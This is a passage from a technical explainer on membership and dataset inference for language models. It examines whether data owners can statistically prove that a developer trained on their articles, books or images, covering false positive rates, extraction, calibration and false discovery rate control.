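Their definition holds the disputed record x fixed and varies the model. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so a developer who deleted x and trained on the rest could have ended up with any of many models. The FPR is the share of those models on which the test would flag x. The argument has four steps:

1. An owner who accuses a developer must show that the test has a low FPR.
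2. The FPR is a probability over models trained without x.
3. The owner cannot train those models.
4. Anything the owner can measure instead is a different quantity, and nothing guarantees that the two are close.

Few people would dispute that an accuser has to show a low FPR. It is harder to justify defining the FPR over models trained "without x", because the phrase could mean many things. Zhang and colleagues ask whether it should cover training sets that contain a near copy of x, or absurdly large ones. They settle on the coin flip described earlier, in which the developer's data stays the same except for x. Under this definition, a developer who deletes an article but keeps a close paraphrase of it counts as innocent.

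To show with 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, a data owner would need about 300 models trained without x, and the test would have to flag none of them. The owner cannot train these models because of cost and secrecy, though researchers can run this check on small models they build themselves. Even for OLMo 2, whose data and recipe are public, Banaei and colleagues could afford to re-run only the late stage of training, not the 4 trillion tokens before it. With ChatGPT, the data owner doesn't know the training data or the recipe either.

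That leaves the substitutes, and the argument is only as strong as the case against each of them.

### Articles published after the cutoff

The owner usually substitutes articles published after the training cutoff, the date on which the developer stopped collecting data. The developer can't have trained on these articles, so the owner scores 1,000 of them, finds a threshold that only 10 exceed, and reports an FPR of 1%. But the FPR is the share of models trained without a given article that would score it above the threshold, and the owner has tested only one model.

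Zhang and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how much the FPR over models trained without x can differ from the FPR over other articles. Suppose that half of all models trained without x have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while every model has a loss of 1 on every other article it did not train on. The owner flags any article with a loss below 0.5. The owner would then falsely accuse half of the developers who did not train on x, so the FPR is 50%. But an owner who checks the test on later articles will find no false positives, however many articles they use, and will report an FPR of zero.

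Real models do vary, though less than that. Banaei and colleagues compared two OLMo 2 runs that used the same data in a different order. On documents that neither run had trained on, the mean log-probability per token differed by 0.0001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0075. For two runs that differed in 0.135% of their training text, the average difference on documents held out of both was 0.0243, with a standard deviation of 0.0286. Some of that difference may come from the hardware. Even so, the order of the data seems to matter much less than what else the developer trained on, which is what an outsider knows least about.

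Later articles also cover different subjects from earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia articles on a referendum and a film critics' award, both from February 2023, which no article from before 2017 could mention. A rule could flag every article containing no date later than 2022, without querying a model. If every new article mentions its own year, this rule flags all the old articles and none of the new ones, for an apparent TPR of 100% and an apparent FPR of 0%, even if the developer trained on none of the articles.

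The word-counting classifier that did well on WikiMIA was a practical version of this rule. "Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models" had earlier shown that classifiers with no access to the model beat the best published attacks on several such benchmarks. A membership score can pick up the same difference. A model trained on the web of 2022 gives a low probability to sentences about an election in 2024, so its loss on a 2024 article is high. By comparison, an article from 2020 will look like a member even if the developer left it out.

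The groups can differ in format as well as date. In one part of the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues took the text of the inserted papers from LaTeX source files and the text of the held-out papers from PDFs. A model that had trained on neither group separated them with an AUC of 0.84. When both groups were in the same format, its AUC was 0.47 or 0.48, about chance.

The resulting errors can be large. If the standardised ratio were an ordinary z-score, a cut-off of 2.33 would give an FPR of 1%. In the OLMo 2 experiment, that cut-off flagged 48% of the held-out documents, because the other new training data had raised their scores too. Testing more documents at once doesn't help, because it averages out the noise but not the systematic difference. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 held-out arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers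 as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

### O'Reilly books and GPT-4o

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) tests whether OpenAI trained on the paywalled parts of 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that Tim O'Reilly founded. The researchers had lawful copies of the books and used a method called DE-COP, which shows the model a passage alongside paraphrases of it and asks it to pick the original. The model should pick correctly more often for books it trained on. Books published before the model's training cutoff are the possible members, and those published after it are the non-members.

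On the paywalled text, GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.82. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo did relatively better on publicly accessible samples from the books, and the much smaller GPT-4o Mini showed no recognition of either. The AI Disclosures Project (2025), which ran the study, presented the results as evidence that OpenAI had trained its models on non-public copyrighted content.

With 34 books in all, at most 33 can be non-members, so even a book that outscored every one of them would have a p-value of at least 1/34, or about 0.03. Comparing the books therefore cannot show, at an FPR of 1%, that any single book was in the training data.

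The quiz removes some of the time shift, because the model chooses between wordings of the same passage and the topic stays the same. GPT-4o Mini's failure also slightly weakens the explanation that the older books were simply easier to pick out, though a weaker model might miss cues that a stronger one uses. But the alternatives are paraphrases written for the test, so we can't assume they were as likely to be published as the original. Readers may also have quoted the paywalled passages elsewhere. The result is a good reason to ask for an inspection of OpenAI's training data, but it can't replace that inspection.

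### Records from either side of the cutoff

An owner can shrink the time shift by comparing records from just before the cutoff with records from just after it. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues did this with arXiv papers from the months on either side of February 2023, the cutoff of the language model OpenLLaMA. Simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart.

Zhang and colleagues accept that a narrow window can deal with the shift. Their first objection is that it only covers material published just before the cutoff. It would cover almost none of the Times archive, where most of the disputed articles appeared before 2015.

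The window may also miss the training data. Suppose OpenAI had scraped the Times' website in 2022 for a model with a cutoff of April 2023. An auditor who tested articles from March 2023 would find no sign of training, even though OpenAI had used every article published before the scrape. The articles that leave the strongest trace have usually been online for years, long enough for other sites to copy them, so the window excludes the owner's best evidence.

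Cutoff dates are unreliable too. OpenAI acknowledges that its training data may include some material from after the official date, so a few of the supposed non-members may be members. This error mostly protects the developer, because hidden members among the comparison records raise the threshold. It also reduces the power of the owner's test, which is already low.

### Unpublished drafts

The comparison texts could instead come from the owner's files. In a 2024 paper that extended dataset inference to language models, Maini and co-authors suggested comparing a newspaper's published article with unreleased drafts of it. If any of the drafts could equally well have been published, the model should not have an unusually low loss on the published version unless the developer trained on it.

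Drafts are rarely interchangeable with the final version, which is usually more polished and complete, and a model may give the final version a higher probability for that reason alone. A greater difficulty is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list that included "Leo Osborne". (In British statistics, Leo and Osborne are as common as Harry and Potter.) A developer removes every excerpt from the books and trains only on sources such as Wikipedia. The auditor then compares the model's loss on the first book to its loss on a copy in which the hero is named Leo Osborne. The real version will very likely have the lower loss, because Wikipedia has pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. The auditor would then wrongly accuse a developer who had never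 trained on the books.

A correct estimate would require publishing the Leo Osborne version instead, letting it inspire reviews, fan sites and baby names, and training a model on the resulting web. The same problem affects cruder evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but it could have learned to do that from a Wikipedia page.

Most articles have far less influence than Harry Potter. Publishing a council report that nobody quoted may have almost no effect, but the owner would have to show that nobody quoted it. Even without quotation, related text can matter more than the record itself. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the arXiv papers gained more from other papers in the run than from their own inclusion.

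Some researchers respond by widening the definition of a member to include close variants of a training record. Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues show in *What Really is a Member?* (2025) that the tests remain unreliable under the wider definition. The parties could agree, for example, that a text counts as a variant if it shares enough word sequences with the original or is close enough in meaning. An attacker can then alter a real variant until it falls outside the agreed definition but still raises the original's membership score in any model trained on the altered text.

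This lets a disgruntled novelist manufacture evidence by posting the altered text online. An honest developer scrapes it, and a membership test flags the novel even though the developer had excluded it. In experiments, mostly on fine-tuned models, the attack made existing tests perform much worse than random guessing. Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that a test's accuracy on clean data trades off against its resistance to planted text. An FPR measured on later articles doesn't reflect the risk of planted text, because nobody had a motive to plant text about them.

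### Drawing the released item at random

Zhang and colleagues do describe a test whose FPR an owner can bound without training any models, but the owner has to prepare for it before publishing. The owner lists n versions of an item, draws one at random and publishes only that one. Later, the owner computes the membership score of all n versions under the suspect model, and accuses the developer only if the published version ranks among the k highest. The rank lemma gives the error rate:

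- If the owner draws the published version uniformly at random, and independently of the training data and the training run, then FPR ≤ k/n.

If the developer trained a model without the published item, scoring the n versions under that model puts them in a fixed order, and only k of them can occupy the top k places. The draw did not influence the model, so each version was equally likely to be the published one. The chance that the published version is in the top k is therefore at most k/n. This bound holds for every such model, however it behaves, so it also holds on average over all the models that training could have produced.

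In the example of the nine-digit number added to a news article, n is one billion, and the published number would have to rank in the top ten million for an FPR of 1%. The owner can instead score the published number and a random sample of 999 unused ones, and the published number then has to rank in the top 10 of the 1,000.

The lemma also deals with the odd model from the invented case. Suppose that there are 100 versions and the owner accuses only if the published one ranks first, with ties broken at random. One version has a loss of 0 under half of all innocent models and 1 under the rest, and the other 99 always have a loss of 1. The false accusations arise as follows:

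| Published version | Chance of being drawn | Chance of a false accusation if drawn | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The odd one | 1% | 50.5% | 0.505% |
| Any of the other 99 | 99% | 0.5% | 0.495% |
| Total | 100% | | 1% |

An owner who draws the odd version will still accuse an innocent developer about half the time. The lemma bounds the error rate of the whole procedure, including the draw, but not the error rate for a particular version. This is a weaker guarantee than a bound on the FPR defined over models for a fixed record. It is enough for a judge who wants to know how often owners following the procedure would make false accusations, as long as the owner made the draw and can prove it.

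Both conditions in the lemma are hard to meet. Newspapers don't choose their final articles at random from their drafts. In the Harry Potter example, Rowling drew the name at random, but the test failed because the choice of name influenced the training data. The published item therefore has to be something that nobody will quote or discuss, such as a random string hidden in a webpage's code. Methods for marks of this kind are covered below.

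### Replies to the argument

Two later papers try to recover something from passive data. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, treat membership as a medical researcher would treat a drug. Including a record in the training data is the treatment, and its membership score is the outcome. Each record has two potential scores, one if the developer trains on it and one if not, and an auditor only ever sees one of them. They define a causal FPR:

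- Causal FPR = Pr(score without training on the record > threshold), for records drawn from the population of interest

Retraining a model for each record, with a coin flip deciding whether to include it, is a randomised trial. Training one model on a random half of the test records is a trial with "interference", because each record's score depends on which others were included, much as one person's vaccination affects a neighbour's risk. Comparing old articles with new ones after training is an observational study. It has interference too, and it is confounded because the articles' dates and topics affect both their membership and their scores.

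Researchers have long experience of correcting observational studies, and Even and colleagues derive corrections that worked in their experiments, including some on pre-trained and fine-tuned language models. The corrections assume that the auditor has measured every feature that affects both membership and the score, that every kind of record had some chance of being a member and some chance of not being one, and that the training method is fairly insensitive to any single record. A strict split by date breaks the second assumption if date itself matters, because no article from after the cutoff could have been a member. An evaluator can defend such assumptions for a benchmark, but in a dispute the owner would be making them about a training set that the developer keeps secret. When the assumptions hold, the method still estimates only averages over a population, not the effect on an individual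 record.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, agree that proof for a single record is intractable, and they try to produce a list of records with a bounded false discovery rate (FDR). Plaintiffs such as the film company Strike 3, which alleges that Meta infringed at least 2,396 of its films, need such lists. The method gives each disputed record a p-value by counting how many known non-members look at least as much like members as that record does. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to pick a cut-off for many p-values at once. On WikiMIA, with a target FDR of 5%, 4.94% of the records on its lists were non-members, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

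The guarantee requires the known non-members to come from the same distribution as the non-members on the disputed list. WikiMIA met this condition easily because all its non-members are recent articles. In a dispute over an archive, the non-members on the list would be old articles. Liu and colleagues propose calibrating with news from after the training cutoff or with unreleased private documents, but Zhang and colleagues had already ruled out both substitutes. The method produces a reliable list when given good calibration data, but it doesn't provide a way to get that data.

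Good calibration data may not be enough either. Banaei and colleagues had properly matched non-members and a near-perfect reference model, and ran the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target FDR of 5%. The procedure identified no members with the reference ratio, even when half the candidates were members. With the standardised ratio, it identified 54 of 4,832 members and wrongly flagged 3 non-members. When the researchers screened each type of document separately, the reference ratio identified 617 members, but 593 of them were short Stack Exchange posts.

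For ordinary published data, the argument holds for single records in models that outsiders can't retrain. It is weaker for open models such as OLMo 2, where an auditor can approximate the missing counterfactual.

### Extraction

A model that reproduces a long passage word for word provides evidence of a different order. The owner searches for a prompt that makes the model output the disputed text, and needs no marks, calibration data or reference model. Zhang and colleagues consider this a sound form of proof, and explain why by treating it as another ranking. A model that outputs x has in effect put x first among all the plausible continuations of the prompt. If all of those were about equally likely beforehand, then roughly:

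- FPR ≤ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

Prose with a perplexity of 4.5 has about 4.5^50, or 5 × 10^32, plausible continuations of 50 tokens. If an owner tried a million prompts, the false positive rate would be about 2 in 10^27.

The weak point is the number of plausible continuations, which Zhang and colleagues do not define precisely. The prompt "1 2 3 4" really has only one, and a prompt that asks the model to repeat a string already contains the answer. Mangaokar and colleagues point to research showing that language models can often complete sequences they were not explicitly trained on, even ones that share no short runs of words with the training data. Completing a sentence of stock phrases is therefore weak evidence that the model was trained on it. The usual safeguards are an output of 50 tokens or more, unpredictable wording, and a prompt that is short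 or unrelated to the text. Studies that used these safeguards have reported no false positives. Even then, extraction shows only that the words were in the training data, not whether the developer took them from the owner or from another site that reposted them.

The main limitation of extraction as a test is that most training data cannot be extracted. For a model to have even a 1% chance of producing a given 50-token passage in one attempt, its probabilities for the tokens must average about 0.91. At a perplexity of 4.5 they average 0.22, and the chance is about 2 in 10^33. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a single exposure raised the log-probability by 0.022 per token, which over 50 tokens would triple the chance but leave it at practically zero. Papers that the researchers inserted 32 times gained 0.726 per token, which would multiply the chance for the same passage by about 6 × 10^15 and still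 leave it near 1 in 10^17. Given enough records, a test that measures changes in probability can detect a tripling even when extraction is practically impossible.

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) used token probabilities to estimate how easily each of a set of models would produce passages from books. The largest models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. Mark Lemley, a co-author, told 404 Media that the model had essentially nothing from lots of books. Possible reasons for the two exceptions include duplicate copies left in the training data and the books' popularity online.

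Extraction works best on famous works, and the developer is also most likely to have gotten the text of these works from somewhere other than the owner. Failing to extract a little-known book is almost no evidence that the developer left it out of the training data.

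## Comparing a whole dataset with held-out data

A dataset owner who can't extract a text from a model can still pool evidence from many texts. Training once on a document changes a large model's output very little, so a test on one document mostly measures noise. This noise varies between documents, so it averages out over a collection, while training tends to shift the scores of training documents in the same direction.

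Suppose that training raises a record's membership score by 0.1 standard deviations on average. A random member then outscores a random non-member only 53% of the time. An owner could instead compare the average score of a group of members with the average of an equally large group of non-members. At an FPR of 1%, the TPR would be:

| Records in each group | TPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% |
| 100 | 5% |
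| 1,000 | 46% |
| 5,000 | 99.6% |

These figures assume that the records are independent and that their scores follow a bell curve. They would be the same if something other than training had caused the difference of 0.1. If the owner's records scored 0.1 higher only because they were easier to predict, the test on 5,000 records would wrongly flag 99.6% of developers who had not trained on them. The reliability of a pooled test therefore depends on how well the held-out data, the non-members used for comparison, match the owner's records.

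### Distance to the decision boundary

In 2021, Maini and colleagues used a simplified classifier to explain the advantage of pooling. The classifier sorts records into two classes by adding up weighted features. A few features determine the class, and another D features are pure noise with variance σ². The classifier trains once on each of m records. Its margin on a record is how far it places that record on the correct side of the boundary between the classes.

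Training adds each record's noise to the classifier's weights. When the owner queries a training record, the classifier multiplies the record's noise by the copy in its weights, which raises the margin by Dσ² on average. A new record gets no such increase. The noise from the other training records also moves the margin up or down at random, with a standard deviation of σ²√(Dm).

The trace on one record is therefore √(D/m) standard deviations, which shrinks as the training set grows. With D = 900 noise features and m = 50,000 records, it is 0.13, and the best guess about a single record is right about 53% of the time. Averaging the margin over all 50,000 records divides the random variation by √m, so the trace becomes √D, or 30 standard deviations, however large the training set is. Even after the owner subtracts the average margin on public records, which adds some noise, the chance of a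 wrong verdict is about 10⁻²⁶.

Real image classifiers have complicated boundaries, so dataset inference has to estimate the distance:

1. The owner takes some private training records and some public ones, and measures how much each must change before the classifier gives it a different label. With access to the weights, the owner can search for the smallest such change. With labels only, the owner adds noise in a random direction, step by step, until the label changes, and repeats this 30 times.
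2. The owner first does this on a model that they trained on the private records themselves. A small neural network learns to turn the 30 distances into one confidence score, which is lower for private records than for public ones.
3. The owner measures the distances on the suspect model and computes the same scores.
4. A t-test compares the average scores of the private and public records.

A t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. If the averages differ by 0.5 and both groups have a standard deviation of 1, ten records in each group give a p-value of 0.14, and fifty in each give 0.007. The owner claims theft only if the p-value is below a level chosen beforehand.

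Maini and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. When the owner revealed ten private images, the label-only version gave p-values ranging from about 10⁻²⁷ for a fine-tuned copy of the owner's model to about 10⁻² for a copy made with synthetic images alone. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the evidence was weak, with a p-value of about 0.1, for copies trained on the answers the owner's model gave for other images.

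The procedure suits a company whose model someone has copied. A photographer with images but no model would have to train one first, because step 2 needs a model known to have been trained on the data.

### An independent developer with similar data

Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, found that the method also accuses developers who never had the owner's data. Part of their argument is mathematical. The error probability of 10⁻²⁶ assumes that the owner tests all 50,000 training records, but an owner who wants to keep the data private will reveal far fewer. For k revealed records, and a threshold halfway between the values expected for guilty and innocent models, the simplified classifier gives:

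- FPR = 1 − Φ(√(kD / 8m))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With ten revealed records and 900 noise features, the FPR is 44%. More noise features would lower it, but Szyller and colleagues show that they can also make the classifier much less accurate. In the weak-signal case they analyse, 1,000 noise features limit its accuracy to 62%. With 10 features the classifier can be over 99.9% accurate, but the FPR is still 31% after the owner reveals 10,000 records.

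An owner could lower these rates with a stricter threshold but would then miss more thefts, so the formula alone doesn't invalidate the method. Their experiment is stronger evidence against it. They split the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 into random halves and trained a "victim" model on one half and an independent model on the other. With ten private images, the test gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸ for the victim model and 10⁻⁸ for the independent one. Revealing up to 100 images strengthened the false accusation. On CIFAR-100, the p-value for the independent model was about 0.01.

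The 2021 paper included an independent model as a control, and the test did not flag it. But that model was trained on the same public images that the confidence score used as its examples of public data. Such a model should be more confident on the public images than on the private ones, and the test flags models that show the opposite pattern. The difference did go in the expected direction in the label-only tests, so the test was very unlikely to flag the control.

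Szyller and colleagues tried training the confidence score on more data and making its network larger, but neither removed the false positives. They describe two companies that buy financial data from one vendor, which generates a separate synthetic set for each client from the same distribution. Each company could accuse the other of theft. The method can also miss real theft. A thief who trained on the victim's images, altered to make the model resist small changes to its inputs, escaped detection with p-values of 0.15 on CIFAR-10 and 0.43 on CIFAR-100. The thief's model lost 6 and 13 percentage points of accuracy, respectively.

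### Fifty-two scores on the Pile

For language models, Maini, Jia and colleagues replaced the distances with membership scores in *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). They tested the method on the Pythia models, which were trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. The Pile has about 20 subsets, such as arXiv papers, patents and Wikipedia articles, and each has a training part and a held-out part from the same source.

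No single score worked on all the subsets. Six representative scores, including perplexity, Min-K% and the zlib ratio, had AUCs anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, depending on the subset. The researchers therefore computed 52 scores for every text, many of them variants of one another, and let the data decide how to weigh them:

1. The owner supplies the disputed texts and a set of held-out texts, and splits each set at random into halves A and B.
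2. A linear regression on the A halves learns to predict 0 for disputed texts and 1 for held-out texts from their 52 scores.
3. The regression gives each text in the B halves, up to 1,000 per side, a single value.
4. A t-test checks whether the held-out texts have a higher average value than the disputed ones.
5. The owner repeats the procedure with ten random splits and combines the p-values: p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀).

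The test needs the B halves because a regression with 52 inputs can always find some difference between two finite groups of texts. If it were tested on the texts it had learned from, almost every model would appear to have been trained on the dataset. The combination in step 5 is strict. Ten p-values of 0.01 combine to 0.096, just below the researchers' threshold of 0.1.

On the Pythia model with 12 billion weights, the combined p-value was below 0.001 for 19 of the 20 subsets and 0.01 for the other, PubMed Central. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the subsets. To check for false positives, the researchers compared two groups of held-out texts from the same subset. The p-values ranged from 0.58 to 1.00, so the test produced no false positives.

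That check is less reassuring than it looks because the formula in step 5 pushes unremarkable results towards 1. Even ten p-values of 0.2 combine to 0.89. The result also depended on how the researchers handled outliers. They tried six methods, three of which produced false positives on a books subset, the patents, or both, and chose one that produced none. Even a correct test with a threshold of 0.1 could give a false positive for one innocent developer in ten.

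The method needs token probabilities, which the researchers expect a court or other arbiter to obtain. It also needs held-out texts from the same distribution as the disputed ones that only the owner has seen. The researchers suggest using unpublished drafts, but these are seldom interchangeable with the published versions.

### One blogger's posts

A comparison with held-out data can give a false positive even when both sets of texts come from a random split of one writer's work. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, collected posts by a single blogger and divided them at random into three groups. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on one group and used the other two, which the model had never trained on, as the disputed and held-out texts. The test should have found no evidence of training on the disputed texts, but it gave p-values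 of 0.002 or less in all five versions of the experiment, which took between 5 and 25 passages from each post.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in subject between the posts, which grew as they took more passages from each. The t-test also treats passages as independent, although those from one post share a topic and vocabulary. If the scores of passages within a post have a correlation of 0.2, for example, 25 passages carry only as much information as about four independent ones (25 / (1 + 24 × 0.2)). A t-test that counts all 25 as independent will find chance differences between groups of posts highly significant.

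An owner could also cheat by choosing held-out texts that are unusually hard for a model to predict. Zhao and colleagues propose that the arbiter generate the held-out texts instead, using a language model trained on part of the owner's material to write new endings for the rest. Because artificial text differs from real text, they train one classifier to tell the two apart using the text alone and another that also uses membership scores. The second classifier should do better only if the suspect model was trained on the real texts.

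Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested both approaches. The 2024 method gave the right answer in 28 of 32 tests on Pythia models with properly matched held-out data. On OLMo 2 models, it wrongly identified the practice questions of MMLU and DROP, two standard exams for language models, as training data at all three model sizes tested. The held-out data were the exams' own test questions, which an auditor might reasonably have thought a perfect match. The approach using generated texts did poorly when the generators had too little text to train on. With 2,000 documents per subset, the text-only classifier could separate real from generated text with AUCs of 0.79 to 0.90, and the method was right in 12 of 32 tests. It was right in 23 when the generators were trained on nearly all of each subset.

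### A p-value from ranks

Niu and colleagues' method avoids two of these problems. It counts each document as one piece of evidence, however many passages it has, and it replaces the t-test with rank comparisons, which don't require the scores to be normally distributed. The auditor first splits each document into chunks. For arXiv papers, Niu and colleagues used eight chunks of 1,024 tokens.

1. The auditor computes several membership scores for each chunk. A logistic regression, fitted on documents whose membership the auditor already knows, combines them into one number.
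2. The auditor compares that number with the same number for chunks of known non-members. The chunk's p-value is (1 + the number of non-member chunks scoring at least as high) / (the number of non-member chunks + 1).
3. The document's score is the average of cot(πp) over its chunks, where p is a chunk's p-value and cot is the cotangent. This is called the Cauchy combination.

The cotangent makes small p-values count for a great deal:

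| Chunk's p-value | cot(πp) |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 318.3 |
| 0.01 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −3.1 |

A paper with one chunk at a p-value of 0.001 and seven at 0.5 scores 318.3 / 8 = 39.8. A paper with all eight chunks at 0.1 scores only 3.1, although its average p-value is much lower. This ranking is right if a model tends to remember a few passages of a long document and little of the rest. However, a single chunk at 0.999 would cancel one at 0.001. Niu and colleagues cap extreme values, which limits how far any one chunk can move the score.

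On papers from the Pile, a plain average of the chunks' evidence identified only 7.4% of members at an FPR of 1%, less than half the share that the Cauchy combination identified, although the average had a slightly higher AUC. The Cauchy combination therefore helped only at the strict thresholds needed for an accusation.

The document's score has no meaning on its own, so the auditor calibrates it. Calibration documents are known non-members that played no part in building the score. With n of them, the p-value of a disputed document is:

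- p = (1 + number of calibration documents scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 99 calibration papers, a disputed paper that outscores all of them has a p-value of 1/100, and one that outscores all but four has a p-value of 5/100. The reasoning resembles the rank lemma for randomly published items. If the disputed paper is a non-member and is exchangeable with the calibration papers, meaning that swapping them would not change the joint distribution of their scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so its chance of coming first is 1%. The 1 in the numerator counts the disputed paper itself. Without it, a paper that outscored every calibration paper would have a p-value of zero, which no finite comparison can justify.

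The p-value can only take the values 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so a test at a level of 2.5% is in effect a test at 2%. The 1% FPR is also an average over all the calibration sets the auditor could have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that an auditor with an unlucky set can have a much higher error rate every time they use it. The true FPR exceeds 2% if none of the 99 calibration papers in the example falls among the top 2% of non-members, which happens with probability 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%. With 999 calibration papers and the same p-value cut-off of 0.01, the probability is below 1%.

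### Testing the collection

Combining the documents' p-values into one test of the whole collection can produce too many false alarms, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration documents. If those happen to score low, every disputed document looks suspicious at once. Bates and colleagues show this for Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values. With large samples and three times as many tested records as calibration records, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

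Another simple approach is to accuse the developer if any one document has a very small p-value. With 30 documents and an overall error rate of 5%, the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.05 / 30, or 1/600. An auditor would need at least 599 calibration documents to get a p-value that small. Even then, the test would miss a dataset in which many documents look slightly suspicious but none looks very suspicious.

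Niu and colleagues instead compare the two sets of scores directly. They convert each document's score to a number u between 0 and 1, with low values suggesting membership, and compute the energy statistic:

- Energy = 2 × (average distance between a disputed and a calibration document) − (average distance between two disputed documents) − (average distance between two calibration documents)

Suppose two disputed papers have u values of 0.1 and 0.2, and two calibration papers have 0.5 and 0.7. The average distance between the groups is 0.45. The average distances within the groups, counting each paper's zero distance from itself, are 0.05 and 0.10, so the energy is 2 × 0.45 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75. Two identical groups would have an energy of zero.

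To find out whether an energy is unusually large, the auditor pools all the documents, reassigns the labels "disputed" and "calibration" at random, and recomputes the statistic. After B reassignments:

- p = (1 + number of reassignments with an energy at least as large) / (B + 1)

With 999 reassignments, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. If the developer used none of the disputed documents, the false alarm rate stays within its limit as long as those documents are exchangeable with the calibration documents. The shared calibration set causes no problem here because the auditor compares the two groups as wholes.

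A t-test detects a difference in averages, whereas the energy test also responds to differences in spread or shape. The energy test can therefore detect use of the data that a t-test could miss, but it can also reject the null hypothesis because of differences unrelated to training. It would reject even if the disputed documents looked less like members than the calibration documents did, so an auditor should check the direction of the difference before accusing anyone.

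### Naming documents

A publisher suing over particular articles needs a list. Niu and colleagues produce one with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the list's false discovery rate (FDR) below a chosen level q:

1. Sort the p-values of the m disputed documents from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with q × 1/m, the next with q × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the last position at which the p-value is no larger than its limit, and name every document up to that position.

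With 99 calibration documents, 30 disputed documents and an FDR of 10%, the limits are:

| Position | Limit | Possible p-value that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0033 | None |
| 2 | 0.0067 | None |
| 3 | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.0133 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.0167 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.0200 | 0.02 |

With 99 calibration papers, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. The auditor can name papers only if at least three have a p-value of 0.01, or at least six have one of 0.02 or less, or at least nine have one of 0.03 or less, and so on. One or two papers that outscore all 99 calibration papers are therefore not enough on their own. With 299 calibration papers, the smallest p-value would be 1/300, and the auditor could name a single paper that outscored all of them.

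The shared calibration set makes the p-values depend on one another, but Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate (FDR) under this kind of dependence. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of p-value and the same procedure on image classifiers in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*. In one test with a target of 15%, the measured FDR was 14.5%.

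The FDR is an average over many audits, so a judge who sees one list can't conclude that 90% of it is correct. If the developer used none of the 30 papers, the procedure will still list some of them in up to 10% of audits, and every paper on those lists will be wrong.

The guarantee is also stricter than necessary when many of the disputed documents are members. If half of them are, the procedure with a 10% target keeps the FDR to 5%. Liu and colleagues take advantage of this by estimating the share of members from the p-values and multiplying every p-value by the estimated share of non-members. In the example, an estimate of one half would turn 0.01 into 0.005, and two papers would be enough. The adjustment can greatly increase the share of members found and still leave it very low. In one comparison on Wikipedia articles with a 10% target, the share rose from 0.46% to 1.65%.

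### Detecting a collection without naming its members

Niu and colleagues ran both tests on arXiv papers from the Pile, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. For each setting, they drew 1,000 collections of 30, 50 or 100 papers, with members making up 10% to 100% of each collection. The energy test had an error rate of 5%, and the lists had a target false discovery rate of 10%.

When half of the papers were members, the energy test detected about 75% of the collections of 30 papers and all of the collections of 100. The lists included fewer than 10% of the members in that setting, and 11% to 13% when every paper was a member. The measured FDR stayed below 10% in every setting.

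Each extra paper helps the energy test by adding a little to the difference between the two groups, but it doesn't make the list more complete, because each paper must still stand out from the calibration papers by itself. A larger collection made the lists slightly less complete. A scholarly publisher could therefore give a court strong evidence that a developer had trained on papers from its archive, yet be unable to identify more than a handful of them. That would be a problem in a case like the one in New York, where OpenAI disputes the ownership and registration of individual articles. The lists can be much fuller for models that a developer has fine-tuned on the disputed records.

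The energy test doesn't estimate how much of the collection the developer used, because a tiny p-value can come from a few members with strong traces or from many with weak ones.

### Exchangeability

All of these error rates assume exchangeability. For the list, the calibration documents must be exchangeable with the disputed documents that are not members, given the members' scores. For the energy test, all the documents must be exchangeable if the developer used none of them. The auditor must also fix the scoring rule before looking at the calibration documents, because trying several rules and keeping the one that gives the strongest result would break the guarantee.

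The regression in step 1 needs documents of known membership. Niu and colleagues suggest asking the developer, or using old Wikipedia articles and public collections that most developers train on. Poor labels reduce the test's power but don't raise its error rate, as long as the calibration documents are sound. For example, the regression might learn to recognise old articles instead of members. It would then give old and new non-members different scores, but the calibration would fail only if the auditor used one group to judge the other.

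Auditors of published archives usually do exactly that, because their only certain non-members are newer than the disputed texts. Niu and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. Let d be the largest difference, over all possible events, between the probability under the true joint distribution of the scores and the probability under an exchangeable one. The error rates then rise by at most d:

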